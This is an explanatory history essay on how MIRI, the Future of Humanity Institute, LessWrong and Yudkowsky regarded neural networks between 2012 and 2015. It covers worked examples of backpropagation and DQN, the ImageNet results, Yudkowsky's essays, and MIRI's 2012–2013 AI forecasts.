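# How AI Risk Writing Treated Neural Networks, 2012 to 2015

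## Neural networks from 2012 to 2015, and who was writing about AI risk

Between 2012 and 2015, deep neural networks became the leading method for recognising images and speech, and one network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In the same years a small circle of writers, few of whom worked in machine learning, set out much of the case that advanced AI could endanger humanity. They gathered around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and a website called LessWrong. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought their arguments to the widest audience. They wrote mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, and what might follow it. Nobody had built one, so every writer had to make assumptions, stated or not,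 about how it would work. Neural networks were one possible design, though not an obvious one in early 2012.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple, connected units. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer produces scores for labels such as "cat". The units all do nearly the same calculation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

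Programmers set the weights through training rather than choosing them by hand. They start with random weights, run the network on an example whose right answer they know, compare the output with that answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation calculates the direction for all the weights at once.

The smallest network that shows the method has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and so two weights. If the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, then the hidden unit has the value 1 × 2 = 2 and the output is 2 × 3 = 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is (6 − 5)² = 1.

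Backpropagation works backwards from the output to the input. With an output of 6 and a target of 5, the squared error grows at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 per unit of output. The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 2, so the error grows at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4 per unit of that weight. The second weight is 3, so the error grows at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6 per unit of the hidden value. The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its rate is 6 × 1 = 6. Training then subtracts one hundredth of each rate from its weight, which lowers the second weight from 3 to 2.96 and the first from 2 to 1.94. The new output is 1.94 × 2.96, or about 5.74, and the squared error has fallen from 1 to about 0.55.

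Training repeats this over many examples. The method stays practical in a large network because it reuses the rate at a hidden unit, the 6 above, for every weight that feeds into that unit, so a single backward pass covers all the weights.

In the 1980s, several research groups discovered that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer of learned weights, and expectations ran high. But deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, proved very difficult. In the new prologue to a reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) wrote that, in hindsight, deep networks needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had in the 1980s, and that many researchers wrongly concluded that the task itself was too hard.

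### Connectionism, GOFAI and probabilistic methods around 2010

Connectionism is the view that intelligence arises from many simple connected units that learn. Its old rival is GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write explicit rules that operate on symbols. A GOFAI program that forms the past tense of English verbs would contain the rule "add -ed" and a list of exceptions.

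A network contains neither, and the main dispute was whether it can do without them. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce past tenses, first on a set with many irregular verbs and then on 460 verbs that were mostly regular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it mastered the 460 in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs outside the set. For a time during training it produced forms like "broked", a mistake that children also make. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network did badly on some unfamiliar regular verbs. They took this as a sign of a basic failing, that networks are good at associating patterns but bad at mastering general rules. The objection persisted, especially among people who thought of the mind as a symbol-processing computer. Some connectionists tried to reconcile the two views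 by supposing that the brain is a network that, at a higher level of description, runs a symbolic processor.

Probabilistic methods were a separate tradition. A probabilistic program stores degrees of belief as numbers between 0 and 1 and updates them by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. For example, a GOFAI program for diagnosis might contain a rule that fever and aches mean flu. A probabilistic program would instead store the chance of fever in people with flu and in people without it, then use the patient's symptoms to calculate how likely flu is.

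By 2010 GOFAI was well past its commercial peak, the expert systems of the 1980s, though planning software and theorem provers still used it. Most practical applications, from speech recognition to spam filters, used probabilistic and other statistical methods. Only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their prologue that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a long-standing advocate of neural networks, because it used them and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They say most vision researchers thought such a system needed careful design by hand.

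The ImageNet contest supports this account, though the account comes from the side that won. The contest began in 2010 and was held annually. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, then sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history, records that the winning programs of 2010 and 2011 both turned each picture into a set of features that people had designed. They then separated the categories with support vector machines, a statistical method for finding the widest gap between classes of examples.

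### The results of 2012 to 2015

In June 2012 researchers from Google and Stanford University presented a network that had learned to detect cats without being told which pictures contained one. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million stills, each from a different YouTube video, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network learned to reconstruct each image from its own internal description of it, which requires no labels. The researchers then looked for single units that reacted to particular things. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other objects with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. When they removed pictures with faces from the training set, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the unit had learned about faces from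 the data. Other units reacted to cat faces and human bodies.

Dean and Ng (2012) described the work more colourfully for the public in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, a post on Google's blog. They likened the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week. They also compared its billion connections with the roughly 100 trillion in an adult human brain, and concluded that there was plenty of room to grow. The network was still weak at recognising images in practice. After some further training on labelled images, it chose the right category from about 22,000 for 15.8% of pictures, though this was a 70% relative improvement on the best earlier result.

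A few months later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest under the team name SuperVision. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image and so needs far fewer weights than a network that connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. It had eight layers of learned weights and 60 million parameters, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards.

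The contest measures top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky and colleagues report 15.3% for a version of AlexNet trained on extra pictures, and 26.2% for the runner-up. Their best entry trained only on the contest's own data scored 16.4%, which is the figure the organisers give for the winner. With either score, AlexNet led by about ten percentage points.

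Neural networks then took over the contest. Most of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 all the top contestants relied on them. The winning errors on the contest's own training data ran as follows:

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | hand-designed features, support vector machine | 25.8% |
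| 2012 | AlexNet | deep convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several deep convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | deeper and wider convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | very deep networks, combined | 3.57% |

The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers. The last comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which describes a way to train networks of up to 152 layers. A trained person makes about 5% errors on the same task, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so a program first beat the human figure in 2015. The test is narrow, since the program only has to name an object in a photograph. Speech recognition improved at a similar pace. Google reported that its system got 23% of words wrong in 2013 and 8% in 2015, according to *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial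 intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016).

Unlike recognising a picture, which is a single judgement with a known right answer, playing a game takes thousands of decisions, and the score may arrive long after the move that earned it. In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013), a paper from the London company DeepMind, described a network that learned to play Atari games, called the deep Q-network or DQN. Its input was the last four frames of the game, shrunk and converted to grey, and during training it also received the changes in the score. It had no description of the rules and no features designed for a particular game. The team tested it on seven games, using the same architecture and settings for each. It beat all earlier learning programs on six of them and an expert human player on three.

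DQN learns to estimate a quantity written Q(s, a): the total future score that a player can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible from then on, with later points counting for slightly less. A program that has good estimates needs no further strategy, because it can simply take the action with the highest one. After each move the weights θ change by this rule:

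$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]\,\nabla_{\theta} Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the next situation, γ the discount on later points and α the size of the step. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 10. The move earns 1 point, the best estimate in the next situation is 12, and γ is 0.9. The estimate for moving left should have been about 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. It was 1.8 too low, so the weights shift to raise it. The last factor in the formula, which backpropagation computes, is the effect of each weight on the estimate.

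Q-learning was an old method, but researchers had largely avoided combining it with neural networks because its estimates could become unstable. The instability arose because successive frames of a game closely resemble each other and every change in the weights also changes which frames come next. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by storing the most recent million frames of experience and training on random samples of them. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance collapsed when DeepMind's researchers later stopped using this technique.

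Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few weeks after the preprint. AFP's report of 27 January, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), gives Google's confirmation and press estimates of the price, which ranged from $400 million to $500 million. In *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, Kopytoff (2014) wrote that the company had around 50 employees and no commercial product, and pointed to the Atari paper as the best available evidence of its progress. So by early 2014 readers of the business press could have heard of DQN, though not by that name.

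The full results, covering 49 games, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them, and on more than half it reached over 75% of a professional tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. The phrase "human-level control" in the paper's title is generous for the games where DQN stayed below 75%. DQN used the same learning procedure for every game but had to be trained separately on each one. A network trained on one game could not play another well, as described in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

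### MIRI, LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute

MIRI was the oldest of the three groups. It was founded as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, was its leading thinker and wrote for mailing lists and the web before he wrote papers. In a letter to an AI laboratory's mailing list, the institute explained its central idea that once machines design AI better than people do, they could improve themselves repeatedly in an "intelligence explosion", whose outcome would depend on whether their goals were stable and beneficial.

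Around the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute shifted from "movement-building" to technical research, as *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (MIRI, 2013) described it. The institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and put most of the money into a fund for a "Friendly AI team" (*December 2012 Newsletter*, Singularity Institute, 2012). It changed its name to MIRI on 30 January 2013. The technical research had begun in November 2012, weeks after AlexNet's win, with a workshop on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" (MIRI, 2013). Four people took part: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI wrote its papers for mathematicians and computer scientists it hoped to recruit, and its blog for them and for donors and supporters.

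LessWrong opened in 2009 as a community blog about rational thinking. It began with a long series of essays by Yudkowsky, including several from 2008 that deal with neural networks. Anyone could post or comment, and discussions went off topic. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a thread about MIRI's new name, one user soon guessed that friendly AI is hard because nobody can infer intelligence from the interactions of neurons before observing it.

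The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff wrote mostly for other academics and for policymakers, but Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* to reach educated readers in general.

People and texts passed freely between the three. Yudkowsky had published many of his essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog with ties to the Oxford institute, before they moved to LessWrong. MIRI helped run LessWrong and found readers, donors and future researchers there. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI together. An argument, or an assumption about neural networks, could therefore start in a blog post and reach an Oxford philosopher's book a few years later.

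This report traces those assumptions through Yudkowsky's essays of 2008, MIRI's forecasts of 2012 and 2013, its technical papers of 2013 to 2015, *Superintelligence*, and what LessWrong users posted in the same years. The end of 2015 is a sensible place to stop because deep learning was hard to leave out after that. In 2016, for example, Shakirov wrote with AI safety in mind and argued entirely from recent neural network results that human-level AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years.

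The dates of these milestones also limit what we can fairly expect of each text. A MIRI paper from the summer of 2012 could not have mentioned AlexNet. *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, seven months after the DQN preprint and well over a year after AlexNet's win. Bostrom could have known of both, although a book's text is final some months before publication.

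## Yudkowsky's view of neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing about neural networks almost two years before he helped found the institute that became MIRI. In September 1998, a member of a mailing list wrote that artificial networks were so simple, and yet so good at some tasks, that memory, imagination and intuition would surely emerge from them. Yudkowsky (1998) began his reply, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, by defining classical AI (GOFAI) and connectionism. He summed up connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly.

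Yudkowsky's two most quoted essays on neural networks are "The 'Outside the Box' Box", dated 12 October 2007 in the links under his essay "Cached Thoughts", and "Logical or Connectionist AI?", from November 2008. Readers have found three complaints in these and a few other pieces from the same years: that enthusiasts oversold neural networks as new, that resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect success, and that nobody would understand a network that worked. In later disputes about what he believed, people often conflate these complaints.

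### An old idea sold as a new one

In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people who try to think "outside the box" all arrive at the same ideas. He wrote that people outside the field of AI, when asked for a revolutionary idea in it, suggest neural networks. He called this a cached thought, an answer that people retrieve from memory without working it out again. He added that the thought had been around for three decades and that general intelligence had still not been achieved.

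In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky began the history of neural networks with the perceptron of 1957, a network with a single layer of weights. It output yes or no depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs was positive or negative. A perceptron can only learn to separate cases that a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can separate. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that this rules out XOR, the function that outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If you draw the four combinations of inputs as the corners of a square, the two yes cases are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

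Adding layers to a neural network does not help if each layer only multiplies and adds, because a weight of 2 followed by a weight of 3 does the same thing as a single weight of 6. The units in between have to be nonlinear, and for years nobody knew how to train such a network. Yudkowsky dated the solution, backpropagation, to 1974, before it became popular in the 1980s. He found it so obvious in hindsight that he would have guessed the step from perceptrons to backpropagation took a couple of hours, or three days at most, when it actually took seventeen years.

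Yudkowsky used this delay to argue for starting early on the theory of Friendly AI, his name for AI whose goals are reliably good for people. If a simple piece of calculus took seventeen years, he argued, nobody should put off that theory just because AI is thirty years away. One commenter objected that if small steps take that long, superintelligence must be more than thirty years away. Another replied that Yudkowsky's point was about how long the safety theory would take. Both inferences are reasonable, and the example alone doesn't show whether the safety theory or superintelligence will come first.

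Yudkowsky thought better of neural networks than of their advocates. He wrote that backpropagation works well on a wide class of real problems, and that the mathematics behind it is deeper than the mathematics behind programs that deduce that Socrates is mortal. But in his view, advocates had left out the mathematics and presented networks as a revolt against logic. He called their mistake the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, which is to argue that because every AI so far has failed and none had lemon glazing, an AI with lemon glazing will work.

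The argument sounds plausible only if there are just two options, and Yudkowsky listed systems that fit neither. Bayesian networks, which represent how probable facts depend on one another, are parallel and distributed like neural networks, yet programmers can prove that they follow the laws of probability. Google built an Arabic translator with no Arabic speakers on the team. An acquaintance saw this as a triumph for the anti-logic side, but Yudkowsky thought the program was roughly a Bayesian calculation, and Google's Peter Norvig told him it had at least started out as one.

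This criticism of the argument is sound, because the failure of GOFAI is only weak evidence about which of the many alternatives will succeed. But the criticism doesn't settle the more important question of whether the idea is right, since people can repeat a correct idea without thinking.

### Resemblance to the brain

In other essays from this period, Yudkowsky criticized the argument that neural networks will become intelligent because they are built like brains. He wrote that two things that share one property need not share another, so a machine can be as parallel and interconnected as a brain and still do nothing intelligent. He asked why enthusiasts always compared networks to human brains and never to earthworm brains. In his view, a network trained by backpropagation resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that the brain's abilities might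 come largely from the natural selection that shaped it, with neurons contributing little.

Yudkowsky did admire a robot he had seen at a neuroscience seminar, which learned to run in about a minute. It used a network of around twenty neurons, copied from detailed study of an animal's biology. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders understood how the whole network worked.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that the resemblance proves nothing by itself. Brains do establish that some network of simple units can be intelligent, but not how hard such a network is to find. One critic, who had argued the point with Yudkowsky directly, thought the comparison had also produced good forecasts. If networks are like brains, they should gain human-like abilities once they reach a human-like size. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way in 1988 and predicted human equivalence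 in 2028. Yudkowsky later cited him as having predicted AGI for 2010. According to the critic, 2010 was only when Moravec expected a giant computing cluster to match the brain, and nothing in his book suggests that he expected AGI then.

### A network nobody understands

Yudkowsky made the complaint about opacity most clearly in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. He wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades of slow tweaking, but that users had no idea how a network reached its decisions and could not easily find out. Their developers, he added, had not been thinking about Friendly AI. He feared that the world would end up with mature, powerful, publicly available techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI, and that building a friendly one would then mean redoing three decades of work from scratch.

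Yudkowsky had earlier mocked the idea of building AI without understanding how it works, in an analogy about people trying to build machines that do arithmetic. One school in the analogy proposes training neural networks to do sums, even though their creators would never understand how the networks did it. He meant readers to find this absurd, but researchers have since built a great deal of useful software this way.

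"Logical or Connectionist AI?" does not contain this objection. Yudkowsky even wrote there that a neural network is more analysable than a rule-based program, because more of its real processing happens on a chip, where he could examine it. A rule-based program depends on what the person who typed in its symbols was thinking. Evidence that safety was his main worry therefore has to come from the chapter. MIRI returned to the subject in a 2013 essay on transparency.

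### The years of AlexNet and DQN

Few of Yudkowsky's remarks from 2012 to 2015 are both relevant and firmly dated. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) published, he said he did not expect civilisation to handle AI friendliness on its own, and described MIRI's strategy as gathering people who could map the theoretical problems.

On 29 October 2012, weeks after AlexNet's win, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reposted Yudkowsky's old essay for discussion as part of a series that went through his posts in order. The accompanying summary described logical and connectionist AI as just two designs out of many. Nobody commented, although the repost was an easy opportunity to mention AlexNet. That is weak evidence of anything, since people can ignore a four-year-old essay for many reasons.

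The most damaging statement attributed to Yudkowsky from these years is unverified. A LessWrong user remembered reading a Facebook group discussion, between 2014 and 2017, in which Yudkowsky called the deep learning revolution a reason to update his beliefs but still doubted that neural networks were the "royal road" to AGI. The user also recalled, "less clearly", that Yudkowsky leaned towards symbolic AI. The user could not name the group and had found nothing similar in Yudkowsky's published writing.

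A later account on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, describes the same memory and uses the same phrase about a royal road, so one person may well have written both. The later account narrows the date to 2015 or 2016 and omits the hedge about symbolic AI. Another user asked for the post, but nobody replied with a link.

The part about deep learning is believable, but the part about symbolic AI fits badly with the 2008 essay, in which Yudkowsky wrote that GOFAI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He may have changed his mind, or meant something broader by "symbolic". Nobody can tell without the text, so it would be a mistake to base a judgement on this claim.

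### AlphaGo, 2016

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Even without the search, the networks played about as well as strong earlier programs that simulated thousands of games before each move. Early in 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0. When a user in the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* asked how much this mattered, another user replied that Yudkowsky thought it was a big deal.

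In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and won four games out of five. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match, Yudkowsky (2016) used the program to illustrate his older ideas about superhuman AI. He was particularly interested in how it fitted his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance through many firms trading improvements, while Yudkowsky expected a single project with one big insight to jump ahead, and he thought DeepMind had done that.

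Yudkowsky gave DeepMind's Atari system, DQN, as the model of such an insight, describing it as a single program that learned superhuman play on dozens of games from the pixels alone. This description overstates DQN's performance, which fell well short of a professional's score on many of its games, but it shows that by 2016 he took DeepMind's work very seriously. The essay never uses the words "neural network" or "deep learning". He credited the results to "architectural insight". He also mentioned the research effort and computing power that a company can add after an early success, but he treated them as things that follow an insight.

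In the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one user wrote that after hearing about the latest neural network results, he had concluded that Yudkowsky "was probably wrong to bet against them", and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Users who replied argued about what MIRI should do, but mostly didn't question whether Yudkowsky had made such a bet.

One commenter said that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage because it had few resources and needed a design that it could predictably make friendly, while its competitors could focus on capability. He had opposed MIRI's move into AI research for that reason. The only other developed approach he knew of was Paul Christiano's, which aimed to work with whatever technology AI turned out to use, and he was sceptical of that too. Christiano joined the thread, and the two argued for much of it about whether people could train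 an AI to defer to human judgement on philosophical questions.

Another user thought MIRI should study how well modern networks generalise, then work out which parts of the Friendliness problem those networks would make easier or harder. He had also concluded that AI research was more incremental and predictable than LessWrong had assumed, so a sudden takeoff from somebody's garage was probably not the main danger. Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same match. He thought AI was entering a "jumpy unpredictable phase".

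The sceptic doubted that studying networks would get MIRI anywhere. MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, so machine learning researchers had little reason to listen to it and every incentive to keep racing for the next milestone. He saw MIRI's existing plan as a bet that an unfashionable kind of AI would prove much easier or better than the mainstream kind, which he called increasingly unlikely but not impossible. Another reply was that the critics were judging in hindsight, because hedging against the mainstream had been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

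### What he has said since

In a comment on the blog Slate Star Codex, Yudkowsky denied that MIRI had ever assumed AIs would be logical. He wrote that its researchers knew logic represents the real world poorly, but used it because it let them set aside every obstacle except one and study that one properly. His explanation addresses the criticism that MIRI was trying to build AI out of logic, but not the suggestion, which users had made in 2016, that MIRI should have spent more of its time on neural networks.

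In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, would not go all the way to AGI. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 had already gone past the point where he expected the approach to stop, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk the same year, he called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" that engineers nudge until they inexplicably start working. He guessed that something smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer.

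*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, argues against building superhuman AI, and he now has deep learning in mind. A critical reviewer complained that the book reused arguments from an earlier era, when the models in Yudkowsky's posts were hand-coded. That description fits the twenty-neuron robot, but his 2008 essay also explains backpropagation step by step. An Effective Altruism Forum user made a fairer complaint, that Yudkowsky had changed his mind about deep learning sometime between 2008 and 2023 without ever properly explaining why. The Fridman interview provides part of the reason, since GPT-4 did more than he had expected, but it doesn't cover the years of AlexNet and DQN.

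### Did he expect neural networks to fail?

Since about 2022, LessWrong users have reread Yudkowsky's old essays to judge how good a forecaster he was. Critics say he thought neural networks would not work, and they most often quote a comment he left under "Logical or Connectionist AI?". Someone posting under Marvin Minsky's name had claimed that even a network with many layers could not learn to tell one connected shape from two unless it had about as many layers as the image had points. Yudkowsky replied that such a failure would not be surprising and added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

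A defender pointed out that Yudkowsky was answering a particular commenter, and that the networks of the time were very different from later ones. The critic replied that the second half of the sentence refers to a general view, which seems right. The critic then collected the quotations about cached thoughts, earthworms and voodoo dolls, and asked whether someone who anticipated the deep learning revolution would plausibly have written them. This seems unlikely. The defender did not argue otherwise, and granted that the quotations count against Yudkowsky's judgement about which research would work.

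Still, the quotations from Yudkowsky's essays support the claim that he had low expectations of neural networks, but not that he thought they could never succeed. He noted that they had gone thirty years without producing real AI, but added that this fact alone supported no particular conclusion. In the same essay he ruled out GOFAI in the strongest terms, so he was willing to reject a method when he thought he had grounds to. Another user remembered him as fairly agnostic about methods in 2008, apart from ruling out projects like Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common-sense facts. This is also a recollection, but it agrees with the text.

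Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who followed deep learning closely, gives a more generous account. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, but objected mainly that they were black boxes, very hard to make safe enough to trust with great power. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern himself and nearly everyone except Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had little to show beyond success at recognising handwritten digits. Another user, however, remembered being impressed at the time by a 2007 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton showed a network that learned from unlabelled examples to compress handwritten characters into a layer of a few dozen units and then reconstruct them.

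In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky counted neural networks among the powerful techniques that could lead to disaster, which supports Gwern on safety. The claim that Yudkowsky got "only the timing" wrong is harder to defend. His essays give no date for the success of neural networks, so his timing can't be checked, and the mistake he admitted to Fridman was about how far a method could go, not how soon it would get there.

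A defender suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the promise of neural networks, he might have kept quiet, because publicising a dangerous method could speed up its development. This has some support in the AlphaGo essay, where he declined to describe a more general kind of algorithm for the same reason, he wrote, that he does not discuss his ideas for building bioweapons. But he gave no hint that the algorithm was a neural network. As the critic replied, a person with such a secret would more likely avoid the subject than repeatedly make fun of it. He could also have published a hash of his prediction, a string of characters that would have revealed nothing at the time but let him prove later what he had written. Without evidence of that kind, he can hardly claim credit for the prediction.

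Some critics think the argument about Yudkowsky's beliefs misses the point. One user who sides with the connectionists wrote that it does not help much to say Yudkowsky merely thought other methods would be safer "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". On this view, the designs MIRI preferred, which people could understand, were never going to exist. The remark appeared under *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post that challenges MIRI's preference for a different reason, disputing that AI built from other components would be any easier to understand.

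This is the most serious objection, because it applies even if Gwern is right about what Yudkowsky believed. Its force depends on whether another method could have worked. The success of deep learning does not prove that none could, but it does make the bet on another method look unlikely to succeed. In another exchange, a critic of MIRI's neglect of neural networks said that he had always given the institute a very small chance of success, but had still thought it reasonable for at least one team to try, in case the connectionists turned out to be wrong about deep learning.

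## MIRI's forecasts of how AGI would be built, 2012 to 2013

In 2012 and 2013, MIRI's staff and collaborators wrote five texts on when AGI might arrive and how quickly it might improve after that. None of them is about neural networks, but forecasts were a natural place to note new results, because a method that suddenly starts to work is evidence about both when AGI might arrive and how it might be built. The first text came out about six months before AlexNet's win, the second around the time of the win, and the other three in 2013, when the result was already public.

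### Hardware, data and borrowed ideas

The earliest of these forecasts is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, and his colleague Anna Salamon. Its title goes back to *The Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2011 abstract in which Salamon and Bostrom (2011) argued that human-level AI may arrive this century and that machines far more capable than all of humanity could follow fairly rapidly. A preprint of the full paper was online by 31 March 2012, according to Muehlhauser's LessWrong post asking for comments, *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. The paper therefore predates both Google's cat detector and AlexNet.

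Muehlhauser and Salamon listed several things that could speed AI up, including faster hardware, better algorithms and larger datasets. They did not assume that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue. Their example of better algorithms was chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played at world champion level using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and in 2003 a program called Deep Junior did so with a hundredth of that.

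They also expected psychology and neuroscience to help. They cited neural networks, which came from neuroscience, and reinforcement learning, which came from behavioural psychology, as methods that had already advanced AI, and they expected more such borrowing. This was much more favourable to neural networks than Yudkowsky's remarks about earthworms and voodoo dolls. But they cited neural networks as a past success that showed the value of studying the brain, and did not single them out as the likely way to AGI.

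MIRI treated whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a scanned brain on a computer, as a separate route. It thought emulation's arrival might be easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI, because the brain already contains the software and the remaining work is largely engineering, such as building better microscopes and running larger simulations. For AI that people write themselves, nobody knew what software was missing.

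The paper's discussion of data cited the growth of disk storage. A LessWrong reader of the draft replied that bigger disks make room for bigger datasets but do not create them, and asked whether it was obvious that people could make useful ones. ImageNet's labelled pictures were already partial evidence that they could.

Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that there was a significant probability of AI this century. One reader could not see how this followed from their list of factors that might speed up AI development, and another asked for a probability distribution over dates. The complaints were fair, since such a list does not show how much more progress is needed to build AI.

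### How far to trust a date

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI examined other people's predictions of when AI would arrive. The paper cites an essay of 3 October 2012, so they finished it within days of AlexNet's win at the earliest. Few outsiders would have grasped the importance of an image contest that quickly.

They worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled for the institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the 50% year if it was a probability. The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common even among those they classed as expert.

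Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is close enough to be exciting but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them. They found some support for this, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

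Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical forecasts, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts predicting AI 16 to 25 years away. This finding, one of the paper's best known, was a mistake. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace reported that the spreadsheet column they had used to separate experts from non-experts recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The scatter in the forecasts and the preference for dates about twenty years away do not depend on that column.

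Another problem with the sample is that people who expect AI soon are more likely to announce it. *AI Timelines*, from AI Impacts, a forecasting project that Grace worked on later, estimates that the optimism of people who choose to become AI experts shifts their forecasts by decades.

Armstrong and Sotala would have expected poor forecasts even with a perfect sample. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at a task when they can repeat it and quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AGI for 2040 can do neither.

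Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is the part of their paper that bears most directly on neural networks. Grind is progress through hard work and money, which people can often forecast reasonably well. Insight is a new idea, and nobody can forecast well when one will come. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many people predicted AI for the year when computers would match the brain in operations per second or number of connections. Such a forecast treats AI as pure grind and is worth little unless the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed.

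Google's comparison of its 2012 cat detector with the brain illustrates the objection. The brain had about 100,000 times as many connections. That is about 17 doublings, so networks that doubled in size every two years would catch up in around 33 years, in 2045. That date is a forecast of AGI only if a network that size would also be intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala thought whole brain emulation was one of the few routes for which anyone had argued convincingly that grind would be enough.

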